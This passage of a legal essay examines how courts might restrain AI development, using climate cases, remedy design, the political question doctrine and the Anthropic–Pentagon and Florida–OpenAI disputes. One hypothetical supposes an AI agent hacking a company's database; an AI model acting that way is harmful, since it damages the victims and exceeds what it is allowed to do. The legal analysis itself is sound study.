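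Judge Josephine Staton, dissenting, compared the government to one that shuts down its only defences while an asteroid heads for Earth. In her view the Constitution forbids the government from wilfully destroying the nation, and judges could enforce that limit without finding the ideal level of regulation. She also thought an order could count as a remedy even if it only postponed irreversible damage. Voters could not correct such damage at the next election, as they can most mistakes.

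The majority answered that she had given no way to measure how much warming would amount to destroying the nation. It added that all citizens would feel the end of the Republic equally, so nobody would have the particular injury that standing requires. That reasoning is a problem for anyone suing over an AI catastrophe, although a judge could treat a threat to the plaintiff's own life differently.

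The trial judge let the plaintiffs rewrite their complaint without the plan. The Ninth Circuit again ordered the case dismissed in 2024, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, almost ten years after it began.

### Three executive orders and hundreds of decisions

Within months, some of the same plaintiffs brought another suit, *Lighthiser v. Trump*, designed to avoid the problem. The plaintiffs challenged three executive orders promoting fossil fuels. They asked the judge only to stop federal agencies from carrying out the orders, not to require a plan.

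In October 2025, Judge Dana Christensen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana agreed with most of the plaintiffs' argument in *Lighthiser v. Trump*. He accepted an expert's estimate that the challenged orders would add 205 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2027, and found that this would worsen the asthma, floods and heatwaves the plaintiffs faced. He was also inclined to think an injunction would help. Earlier that year, in a case brought by fuel producers, the Supreme Court had said that even "one dollar" of extra revenue would be enough of a remedy. Christensen reasoned that preventing 205 million tonnes of emissions would therefore be enough too.

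Christensen dismissed the case because he could not see how to supervise the injunction. He would have had to examine every climate-related decision by a dozen agencies since January 20, 2025, and work out whether each one carried out the challenged orders or rested on something else. Some of the documents in evidence never mentioned the orders, and others cited them alongside other legal authority. Federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, and a ban on "implementing" a policy did not meet that standard. Christensen was plainly unhappy with the result and wrote that he would welcome the case back if the Ninth Circuit disagreed.

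On June 2, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges, appointed by Presidents Obama, Biden and Trump, upheld the dismissal of *Lighthiser v. Trump*. Reason's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Lighthiser v. Trump Kids' Climate Suit* quotes their opinion, in which they repeated Christensen's worry about holding hearings with the parties "until the expiration of [their] collective lifetimes". They were stricter than he had been about causation, reasoning that agencies might have made the same decisions without the executive orders. When the plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, no judge called for a vote, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Lighthiser v. Trump*.

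The plaintiffs' lawyers complain in Our Children's Trust's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses the Case* (2026) that they must now fight the government one agency action at a time. By November they were doing so. Drugmand (2026) reports in *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump’s EPA* that 21 young people have challenged the EPA's repeal of its carbon limits for power plants. If they win, the judges can cancel the repeal without supervising anyone for decades, but that would restore only one rule.

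Someone suing over AI would face the same choice. A judge could cancel a particular export licence or an exemption from a testing rule, if the law let the plaintiff challenge it. A request to stop the government from promoting reckless AI development would face the same obstacle as the request in *Lighthiser*.

### A minimum, with the means left to government

Courts in Europe have ruled against governments by setting a minimum or a deadline and letting those governments choose the policies to meet it.

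The Dutch foundation Urgenda sued the Netherlands for cutting emissions too slowly. The government was working towards a European target of 20% below 1990 levels by 2020. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25%, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld the order. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, had reported that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40%. The judges chose the bottom of that range, which gave the government the benefit of the doubt.

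The state objected that Dutch courts may not order parliament to pass laws. The Supreme Court answered that the order required a result and left ministers and parliament free to choose the measures. It also rejected the argument that the Netherlands was too small to matter, since every country is responsible for its own share. Checking compliance required one number and one date. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* lists the ruling as implemented, although the country narrowly met the target, helped by the pandemic's reduction in travel and industrial activity.

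In *Neubauer* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set emissions targets for the years after 2030. The existing law required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 but did not set adequate targets for later years. The court found that the country would use up most of its remaining emissions budget by 2030, so people who were young in 2021 would later face drastic restrictions on their freedom. The legislature acted within months and also raised the 2030 target to 65%.

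In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who are especially likely to die in heatwaves. The court let the association sue on its members' behalf but rejected individual claims by four of the women because none had shown a serious enough personal risk. The judges held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had never calculated how much more greenhouse gas it could emit. They did not calculate the amount themselves. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament then declared that the country was already doing enough, which shows that a court order to a government depends on the government's cooperation.

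Judges in these countries could enforce a duty that the law already placed on governments. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges governments to protect people's lives from known dangers, including those that private companies create. A Hague court relied on the convention again in January 2026 to find against the Netherlands over Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Fair Share Obligations in Climate Change Litigation* (2026). The American Constitution mostly limits what the government may do to people. Adler (2025), in *Climate Change and Constitutional Overreach*, points out that the United States has no tradition of constitutional rights that would let courts order the government to act. He also argues that constitutional climate suits threaten to lock in one policy and shut down political debate. That criticism fits *Juliana* better than *Neubauer*,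 where parliament still chose the policy and went further than the judges had asked.

An Australian court reached a different result from the European courts. In *Pabai* (2025), two community leaders from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait argued that Australia had been negligent in setting its emissions targets. Justice Michael Wigney found that the government had paid little real attention to the best available science when it set several of them. He still dismissed the claim, because emissions targets are a matter of core government policy and the law of negligence gave him no suitable way to judge them. He told the islanders that their remedy lay in advocacy and voting.

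In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised the United Nations that countries have binding duties to prevent serious harm to the climate, and that a country that breaches them may have to stop the breach and pay compensation. The court added that a country does not escape responsibility because many others contributed to the harm. The opinion itself is not binding, but national courts can cite it. Much of the opinion rests on climate treaties, and AI has no equivalent treaties.

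### Shell and the missing percentage

When a court issues an order against a company, the company's customers can go elsewhere, a problem that orders against governments mostly avoid. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The order covered emissions from customers who burn Shell's fuel, which make up around 90% of the total.

An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions but could not determine what percentage cut to require in the emissions from customers' use of its products. The scientific studies covered what the world or an industry should do, not what a single company should do. A company that sold gas to replace coal, for example, could increase its own emissions while reducing the world's.

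The judges also doubted that the order would work. Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* describes their concern that other sellers would replace whatever Shell stopped selling. Shell could even have met much of the target by no longer trading fuel that other companies produce, and someone else would then have traded it.

According to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026), Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the case, argues that a duty to cut emissions requires little of Shell if it sets no target. The Dutch Supreme Court heard the group's appeal on May 22, 2026. A judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026).

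Most plaintiffs suing an AI developer are in Milieudefensie's position. A judge might well accept that the company must take care not to cause a catastrophe, but the plaintiff would need evidence of what that duty requires for the company's next model and of what its rivals would do.

### Stopping one developer out of five

How much a court reduces the risk by stopping one developer depends on what its rivals do. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and that the risks are independent. The total risk for the year is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If a court stops one developer and the others carry on as before, the risk falls to about 3.9%. Over ten years, stopping one developer lowers the risk from about 39.5% to 33.1%.

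Under *Massachusetts v. EPA* that should be a good enough remedy, since the order removes about a fifth of the danger. But suppose the halted company's customers, engineers and chips move to its four rivals, raising each rival's yearly risk from 1% to 1.25%. The total then returns to 4.9%, the same as before the order. If the rivals take over only half of the work, the total is 4.4%. If they take over all of it and are less careful, so that the same work carries 50% more risk, the total rises to 5.4%, leaving the public worse off than before the lawsuit.

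This argument differs from the one the EPA lost in 2007, that growth in China and India would cancel out American savings, because in the AI example the rivals grow as a result of the order. China's emissions were going to grow whatever the EPA did about American cars, so regulation would still have left the world with less carbon dioxide than no regulation. The fuel producers' case makes the AI developer's argument harder for plaintiffs to answer. The Supreme Court relied there on common sense about how car buyers and fuel markets behave, and a developer could ask a judge to apply the same common sense to people who want a chatbot.

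If a court stopped one developer, it is uncertain how much of its work would move to rivals. Chips can be leased and engineers can change jobs, but a rival may lack the spare capacity or know-how to do the same research. Some companies may be racing mainly because a competitor is, so stopping the leader could slow the rest. A judge would need evidence on these questions from people who know the industry, and the best-informed witnesses would mostly work for the defendants.

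The assumption that the risks are independent also matters. If all five developers used the same flawed safety method, and it would fail either for all of them or for none, the total risk would be only 1%, and stopping one company would not reduce it.

If the plaintiffs sued all five but two were abroad and out of the court's reach, stopping the other three would leave a risk of about 2%, plus the risk from any work that moved overseas.

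### Four orders a judge might write

The orders that plaintiffs might seek over AI differ a great deal in how easily a judge could write and enforce them.

| Order | What the judge might write | What someone would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Total halt | The defendants may not train or release any model above a stated size until the court says otherwise | Computing records, electricity use, sworn statements from staff |
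| Halt until outside testing | The company may not run the named model, even internally, until named testers have filed a report on listed dangers | Whether the testers had proper access and filed the report |
| Disclosure of test results | The company must hand over the listed test reports to a named recipient by a set date | Whether the reports arrived and were complete |
| Order to legislate | Parliament must pass rules for frontier models by a set date | Whether the law exists, and perhaps whether it is adequate |

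The four advocacy groups want the court in San Francisco to order something close to a total halt. Such an order would be less vague than the injunction in *Lighthiser*, because whether a company is training a large model is a yes-or-no question. The judge would still have to decide whether improving an existing model counts as making a new one, and whether the halt covers security fixes. Counting the computing operations used in training would help. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but developers can make a model much more capable without crossing that kind of threshold.

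Ending the halt would be harder. Sooner or later the company would ask the judge to lift it, and the judge would have to decide when AI had become safe enough, which is the sort of open-ended job that the *Juliana* majority refused. Plaintiffs who wanted the halt to start before trial would also normally have to put up money to cover the defendant's losses in case the injunction turned out to be wrong. Judges sometimes waive or reduce this requirement for public-interest groups, but the losses from idling a leading AI company would be enormous.

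Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges have had to limit injunctions to what gives the plaintiffs complete relief. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* notes that a nationwide order may still be allowed when the plaintiffs cannot get complete relief without one. A halt meant to prevent a global catastrophe might meet that test, because nobody can protect one person from such a catastrophe without protecting everyone else. If a company could fix the harm for one person at a time, as with the misuse of personal data, the injunction might cover only the people who sued.

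A halt until outside testing would require much less of the judge, and a recent Norwegian case is a model for it. On November 13, 2026, Norway's Supreme Court cancelled the production approvals for three oilfields in a case about what an environmental impact assessment must cover. The judges did not have to decide how much oil Norway should produce. Green (2026), in *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, criticizes parts of the judgment, but he measures it against the purpose of making decisions transparent and democratically accountable, which suits AI testing well. But the Norwegian judges were enforcing an existing legal duty to assess the fields. Where no law requires an AI developer to test a model, a court would have to find that duty in the general law of negligence or nuisance.

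The order would need careful wording. One that applied only from the day of release would have come too late to prevent the July break-in. The judge should also avoid writing "until the model is safe", because deciding what counts as safe would put the judge back in charge of policy. The order could instead last until testers confirm that they have finished their tests. Courts have some experience of supervising a software company. After the American government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code monitored it for years, although Microsoft had agreed to that in a settlement.

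Testing could also be more effective than a ban. If testing cut one developer's yearly risk in half, to 0.5%, the total in the example with five developers would fall from 4.9% to 4.4%. That is about half the reduction a ban would achieve if no work moved to rivals, but a testing delay of a few weeks gives customers and engineers much less reason to leave than a ban does. The risk would fall only if the company fixed the problems that testers found.

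Disclosure would be the easiest order to write and enforce, but it has the weakest link to the danger. Someone suing over a feared catastrophe would have to show that publishing test results would probably make it less likely, and a judge could reasonably call that speculative. Disclosure could be a complete remedy, though, for someone whose injury is the lack of information. The voters in *FEC v. Akins* had standing because they could not get facts about a lobbying group that, on their reading of the law, it had to disclose. If Congress gave the public a right to see AI test results, a person refused them could sue on the same basis without having to prove anything about catastrophes.

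Courts are already ruling on disclosure requirements in climate cases. *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (Sarliève, 2026) reports that on June 25, 2026 a Paris court ruled that the oil company TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas. American companies, unlike TotalEnergies, can object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit has let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but has blocked for now its rules on other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. An AI developer would probably have a weaker objection to publishing measured test scores than to publishing its opinion of the chance of catastrophe.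 Some test results, such as a list of the software flaws that a model can exploit, would help attackers, so the judge might have to restrict them to a regulator or to experts bound to secrecy.

An American federal court cannot order a government to legislate. Hurwitz wrote that the other branches' failure to act does not give judges the power to act in their place. A European court might consider such an order, but *Urgenda* would be difficult to copy. The Dutch judges could take the 25% emissions cut from a scientific body whose findings governments had accepted. Judges choosing a maximum yearly risk from AI would have no such backing for their number, and Milieudefensie lost on appeal because there was no agreed number.

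*KlimaSeniorinnen* would be easier to adapt. The European Court of Human Rights looked at whether Switzerland had set overall and interim limits on its emissions, kept them up to date with the evidence, and could show that it was meeting them. A court could check a government's AI policy in much the same way without choosing the limits itself. A country with no rules for frontier models would fail, but one with weak rules might pass unless the judges were willing to say how strict the rules had to be.

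## The political question doctrine applied to AI

Under the political question doctrine, a federal judge can refuse to decide a case because the question belongs to Congress or the President, even when the plaintiff has standing and an order would help. OpenAI raised the doctrine against Tamlyn Hunt, whose case failed before the judge needed to consider it. Other defendants will probably raise it in most large AI cases, but it covers much less than its name suggests.

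### Six reasons to refuse

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baker v. Carr* (1962). Tennessee was still electing its legislature from districts based on a 1901 law, although its population had grown from two million to more than three and a half million and had shifted between counties. Voters in the crowded counties complained that their votes counted for less. The trial court refused to hear the case because it concerned the distribution of political power. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to two and listed six reasons for calling a question political:

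1. The Constitution's text gives the issue to Congress or the President.
2. There is no legal standard that a judge could find and apply.
3. A judge would first have to make a policy choice that is not for judges to make.
4. Deciding the issue independently would show a lack of respect for the other branches.
5. There is an unusual need to stick to a political decision already made.
6. It would be embarrassing for different branches to give different answers.

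A judge can dismiss a case as a political question only if at least one of these factors is inseparable from the case. None of them applied in the Tennessee case. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection gave judges a familiar standard, and neither Congress nor the President had decided the matter.

*Nixon v. United States* (1993) involved a genuine political question. Congress impeached Walter Nixon, a federal judge convicted of lying to a grand jury, and removed him from office. A Senate committee had heard the evidence, and Nixon argued that the Constitution required the whole Senate to "try" him. The Supreme Court refused to review the procedure because the Constitution gives the Senate the "sole" power to try impeachments, and the Court found the word "try" too imprecise for a court to enforce.

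### The two factors that matter most

The U.S. Supreme Court read the doctrine narrowly in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012). Congress had passed a law allowing Americans born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace on their passports. The State Department refused because its policy was to take no position on the city's status. When the parents of a boy born there sued, the lower courts called the case a political question.

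Eight justices disagreed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the boy was asking a court to decide whether he had a right under a statute and whether that statute was constitutional, which judges do all the time. He was not asking it to settle the status of Jerusalem. Roberts called the doctrine a "narrow exception" to the duty to decide cases and mentioned only the first two factors from *Baker*, but he did not say that the other four no longer applied. Lawfare's *Supreme Court Holds No Political Question in Zivotofsky* noted that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's separate opinion seemed to leave lower courts room to use them.

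The boy's claim was fit for a court to decide, but he still didn't get the passport he wanted. When the case returned to the Supreme Court in 2015, the justices struck down the statute because only the President can recognise foreign governments.

The second factor can be enough on its own. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), five U.S. Supreme Court justices relied on it to hold that federal courts cannot decide claims that election maps are too partisan. North Carolina's Republican legislators had told their mapmaker to produce ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones, and Maryland's Democrats had redrawn a district to take a seat from the Republicans. The majority agreed that the maps were highly partisan. But the law allows some partisanship in drawing districts, and the majority found no standard in the Constitution for deciding how much is too much. By contrast, judges can enforce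 equal population by counting people, and they can forbid racial discrimination without asking how much of it is acceptable.

A question is not political in the legal sense just because people argue about it or because it could swing an election. Federal judges rule on abortion, gun ownership and the powers of the President. Chief Justice Roberts, quoting an earlier ruling, wrote that courts cannot avoid a case merely "because the issues have political implications". Some questions that divide the country only require a court to interpret a statute. How the Senate hears evidence can be a political question even though few voters care about it. Public disagreement over whether to slow AI development therefore doesn't determine whether a court can hear a lawsuit about it.

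The doctrine doesn't bind state courts. The *Baker* majority explained that it arises from the relationship between federal judges and the other branches of the federal government, not from their relationship with the states. In *Rucho* the majority pointed to state law as another way to control partisan electoral maps, and Pennsylvania's highest court had already struck one down under the state constitution in 2018. North Carolina's highest court did the same in 2022 but reversed itself the next year, after an election had changed its membership, and held that state courts could not decide the question either. A plaintiff who sues in state court instead of federal court may therefore face a similar doctrine there.

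### Nuisance suits over the climate

Federal judges have disagreed about whether they can hear climate cases, which rely on the same broad law of nuisance that many AI plaintiffs would use. In *California v. General Motors*, the state sued six carmakers for damages, arguing that exhaust from their vehicles contributed to a public nuisance. A federal trial judge dismissed the case in 2007. He thought he would have to balance lower emissions against economic growth, the kind of policy choice described in the third *Baker* factor. California dropped its appeal in 2009, so no higher court reviewed his decision.

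Residents of Kivalina, an Alaskan village on a barrier island, sued a group of energy companies in the same federal district. The sea ice that had protected the village from storms was disappearing, and the residents wanted the companies to pay the estimated $400 million cost of moving it. In 2009 the trial judge dismissed the suit for lack of standing and as a political question, reasoning that elected officials should be the first to decide who was at fault for global warming and who should pay for it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2012 because the Clean Air Act had displaced the claim, so it did not have to decide whether the trial judge was right about the political question.

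The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers New York and Connecticut, took the opposite view in *Connecticut v. AEP*, days before the Kivalina ruling. The trial judge had thought that ruling on power plants' emissions would require her to balance economic, environmental, foreign policy and security interests. The appeals judges went through all six factors and found that none applied. They saw the case as an ordinary nuisance dispute between American plaintiffs and American companies over pollution in America, and thought that deciding it would not set national climate policy. The Supreme Court rejected the claim on other grounds in 2011. As Adler notes, the eight justices who took part were evenly split on standing, so their decision did little to settle which climate cases federal courts can hear.

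May (2008), in *Climate Change, Constitutional Consignment, and the Political Question Doctrine*, had already criticised the early dismissals on similar grounds. The Constitution doesn't assign climate change to Congress or the President, federal judges had been hearing disputes over interstate pollution for a century, and the elected branches had already made some basic choices about climate policy. May conceded that nuisance law is an unwieldy way to deal with global warming. But he thought judges should let plaintiffs present evidence and reject weak cases for failing to prove unreasonable harm.

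### Kuh's case for hearing the suits and Adler's for restraint

Judges who dismissed climate suits on other grounds often gave much the same reason. In *The Legitimacy of Judicial Climate Engagement*, Kuh (2019) counted well over thirty American suits that raised core questions of climate policy and found that no court had let one go to trial. Some judges relied on standing, others on political questions or displacement, but she thinks they were all uneasy about overriding elected officials. In 2023, however, a group of young people won a trial against Montana, and the state's highest court upheld the result in 2024. They won in state court, relying on the Montana constitution's guarantee of a clean and healthful environment, which the federal Constitution does not contain.

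Kuh thinks the judges' unease is misplaced because children and future generations cannot vote, and an industry-funded disinformation campaign has distorted the debate among people who can. She argues that courts are relatively good at protecting interests that elections neglect and at telling sound science from posturing, so hearing these cases would strengthen democracy. At the very least, she wants judges to explain better why the Constitution requires them to stay out.

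Adler wants judges to stay out of constitutional climate claims, though his argument rests mainly on what rights the Constitution contains, not on the political question doctrine. He points out that if the Constitution forbade the government to permit anything that might threaten the nation, people could also sue over reckless public finances or national security policy. He cites *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), in which the Supreme Court held that officials had not violated a four-year-old boy's constitutional rights when they failed, despite warnings, to protect him from his violent father. If that was not a violation, Adler finds it hard to see how failing to regulate emissions could be one. The same reasoning would defeat a claim that the government has violated the Constitution by failing to regulate AI.

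The two positions conflict less over private companies. Adler accepts that since the 1600s people have been able to use nuisance law to defend their property against pollution. A legislature can also override a nuisance ruling with an ordinary statute, so the ruling would not lock in a policy as a constitutional right would. His argument for restraint is strong against claims of a constitutional right to protection from AI but much weaker against nuisance suits against developers.

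Only part of Kuh's argument applies to AI. Future generations have at least as much to lose from human extinction as from a warmer climate. But AI developers have publicly warned about the dangers of their own technology, which makes it harder to argue that judges must step in because an industry has misled voters.

### Four lawsuits and six factors

The table applies the *Baker* factors to four hypothetical lawsuits against an AI developer or the federal government. In the first, an AI agent hacks a company's database, and the company sues the agent's developer for its losses. In the second, a nonprofit asks a judge to ban the training of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than humans at almost everything. The third challenges a military strike on a target that an AI system selected, and the fourth challenges an international agreement limiting AI development.

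| Factor | Hacked database | Superintelligence ban | AI-selected target | AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution gives the issue to another branch | No | No | Largely | Largely |
| No standard for a judge to apply | No | Disputed | Yes, for the wisdom of the strike | Yes, for the wisdom of the terms |
| Policy choice needed first | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Disrespect to other branches | No | Slight | Serious | Serious |
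| Need to stick to a decision already made | No | No | Yes, during a war | Yes, if other countries rely on it |
| Embarrassing conflict between branches | No | Possible during negotiations | Yes | Yes |
| Likely result in federal court | Judge hears it | Could go either way | Usually dismissed | Depends on the legal claim |

**The hacked database.** Judges already have standards for this case in negligence law and computer-crime statutes. Strong interest from the White House and Congress would not make the break-in a political question. The analysis would change if the agent had been working for an American intelligence agency, because the developer might then argue that the court was reviewing a secret operation.

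**The ban on superintelligence.** The Constitution does not mention AI. It gives Congress power over interstate commerce, but courts routinely hear disputes about commerce, so the first factor doesn't apply. The developer would argue that this case is like *Rucho* because the law lets companies impose some risk on the public, as carmakers and chemical plants do, and a judge would have to decide how much risk from AI is too much.

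The plaintiff could answer that juries decide questions of degree whenever they ask whether a driver was careless. That is a good answer in most negligence cases, where a jury asks whether the defendant should have taken some further precaution, but it is weaker when the plaintiff wants to forbid the activity altogether. Suppose the evidence showed a 2% chance that the system would cause a catastrophe and a 50% chance that it would cure most cancers. Under nuisance law, a judge must weigh the harm against the usefulness of the activity, but no rule specifies how many cures would justify a 2% chance of catastrophe. The judge in *General Motors* would probably call that a policy choice, while under the Second Circuit's reasoning the plaintiff would have a chance to present the evidence.

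The *Juliana* majority cited *Rucho* when it dismissed the young plaintiffs' climate case, though it did not call the case a political question. A statute could remove most of the difficulty of finding a legal standard for courts to apply. If Congress banned training runs above a certain size, a judge would only have to interpret the law and determine whether a run exceeded the limit.

The main precedent on suing the government over a military strike is *El-Shifa v. United States*. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that President Clinton linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners denied any link and sued. The full D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case in 2010, holding that a court cannot review whether a decision to attack was a mistake. Families whose relatives died because an AI system picked the wrong building would face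 the same rule, because even a claim that blamed the software would require the court to decide whether the attack was justified.

The *El-Shifa* judges distinguished the wisdom of an attack from the government's legal authority to carry it out. In a separate opinion, Judge Kavanaugh declined to use the political question doctrine because some of the owners' claims relied on statutes. He would have rejected the claims as legally weak instead. Under his approach, if Congress required a human to approve each strike, a court could decide whether officials had obeyed, provided somebody had standing and a right to sue.

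The doctrine can also block a suit against a manufacturer. In *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007), the family of Rachel Corrie, an American activist killed in Gaza, and several Palestinian families sued the company that made the Israeli army's bulldozers. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case because the United States had paid for the bulldozers, so ruling against Caterpillar would have required the court to question the decision to give Israel military aid. The U.S. Department of Justice relied on *Corrie* in its *Brief for Appellees* (2024) when Palestinian groups and individuals sued President Biden over American support for Israel's war in Gaza, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. A developer whose targeting software reached a foreign army through American aid could use the same defence. The defence would be weaker if the army had bought the software with its own money.

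The outcome may also depend on how the company defends itself. In *Taylor v. Kellogg Brown & Root* (2011), a Marine sued a contractor over an electric shock at a base in Iraq. The contractor blamed the Marines' decisions about wiring, and the appeals court dismissed the case because evaluating that defence would have required it to review military decisions. An AI company could argue that officers ignored its instructions for using the software. But in *Al Shimari v. CACI* (2016), Iraqis alleged that a contractor had taken part in torturing them at Abu Ghraib prison, and the same court held that they could sue over acts that were unlawful when committed, even if the military had been in control. A jury later awarded them $42 million.

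Suppose the President agrees with several other governments to cap the size of AI training runs. A judge would not hear a complaint that the cap is too high or too low, and might not even decide whether the agreement needed Senate approval as a treaty. In 2001 a federal appeals court treated that as a political question when unions and manufacturers challenged the North American Free Trade Agreement.

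Suing to enforce the agreement would be difficult too. The Marshall Islands, a former US nuclear test site, sued the United States, claiming it had broken a treaty promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The Ninth Circuit rejected the suit in 2017, partly because a judge would have had to supervise the negotiations.

Courts are more likely to decide a lawsuit based on an American statute. In *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), the Secretary of Commerce had agreed not to report Japan for exceeding whaling limits in return for its promise to stop commercial whaling. A report would have triggered sanctions, and conservation groups argued that a statute required the Secretary to make one. The Supreme Court agreed to interpret the statute despite the effect on relations with Japan, then ruled for the Secretary five to four. An AI company fined under the new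 cap could likewise ask a judge whether Congress had authorised the fine.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's finding that its Claude models were a supply-chain risk, meaning that relying on them could endanger military systems. Two federal courts reviewed the finding.

The dispute began over contract terms. Anthropic signed a $200 million deal with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The deal prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept similar wording,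 and it refused on February 26. On March 3 he formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

Hegseth relied on two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to two courts to challenge him. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Lin did not consider Anthropic's products a meaningful threat to national security.

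On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation under a 2018 law on government purchasing security. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority found enough support for the Pentagon's decision and rejected the retaliation claim.

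The judges asked whether the statute covered the kind of finding Hegseth made, whether the evidence supported it, and whether he was punishing Anthropic for its opinions. Neither court had to decide whether the military should have autonomous weapons, a question no judge could easily answer. The judges followed the approach of *Zivotofsky*, in which Congress had written a rule and a court could check whether officials had followed it.

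Judges can hear a security case and still defer heavily to the government. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic gained little by having its case heard. But a court that reviews a decision can at least make officials give reasons and produce evidence, and they would have had to do neither if the court had dismissed the case under the political question doctrine.

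Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Deciding that point takes the least military judgment, because it depends largely on what the statute requires and what the Pentagon sent. Anthropic received its notice by email the day after Hegseth made his decision.

The petition still appeared to be pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

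## Lawsuits in state courts to restrict AI development

Tamlyn Hunt might have got further in a state court. The Constitution limits only federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that state courts can hear plaintiffs whom a federal court would have to turn away. During 2026, ten states and several nonprofits sued AI developers in state courts, and some of them asked a judge to stop the development of new models.

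### Who can sue in a state court

Some states copy the federal standing test. But California's constitution has no "cases" and "controversies" clause, so the legislature, and voters through ballot initiatives, largely decide who may sue under each statute.

State attorneys general can sue even more easily, because statutes authorise them to sue on the public's behalf. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, for example, lets the attorney general seek an injunction against anyone who is breaking the act or is likely to break it. The attorney general does not need an injured client. A risk that is the same for everyone in the state, which counted against Hunt, is not an obstacle either, because the attorney general represents them all.

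Defendants find it hard to move a state's lawsuit to federal court. A state is not a citizen of any state, so its suits do not qualify as disputes between citizens of different states, and the defendant usually has to show that they raise a question of federal law. OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court in July, and the state asked the judge to send it back (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). Florida had disclaimed all federal claims, but one of its counts uses violations of a federal children's privacy law as evidence that OpenAI acted unfairly under state law. The federal court returned the case in September, holding that a state claim based on a violation of federal law did not give it jurisdiction, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). OpenAI can still argue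 in state court that federal law overrides Florida's claims.

Moving a nonprofit's case to federal court can backfire on the defendant. If the nonprofit lacks federal standing, the judge has to return the case to state court, where it continues.

### Florida's demand for outside safeguards

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1 in the circuit court of Highlands County, is mainly about ChatGPT. The state alleges that OpenAI advertised the chatbot as safe and reliable while knowing that it could encourage suicide and violence and addict children. Four of the ten counts rely on the deceptive practices act. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Nine counts also name Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant.

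Florida asked for damages, penalties and permanent orders about children's data and misleading claims. The penalties alone would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The act allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and the state alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a judge counted 20,000 children as one violation each, the maximum would be $200 million, or about 0.02% of OpenAI's valuation by investors, which the state puts at $850 billion.

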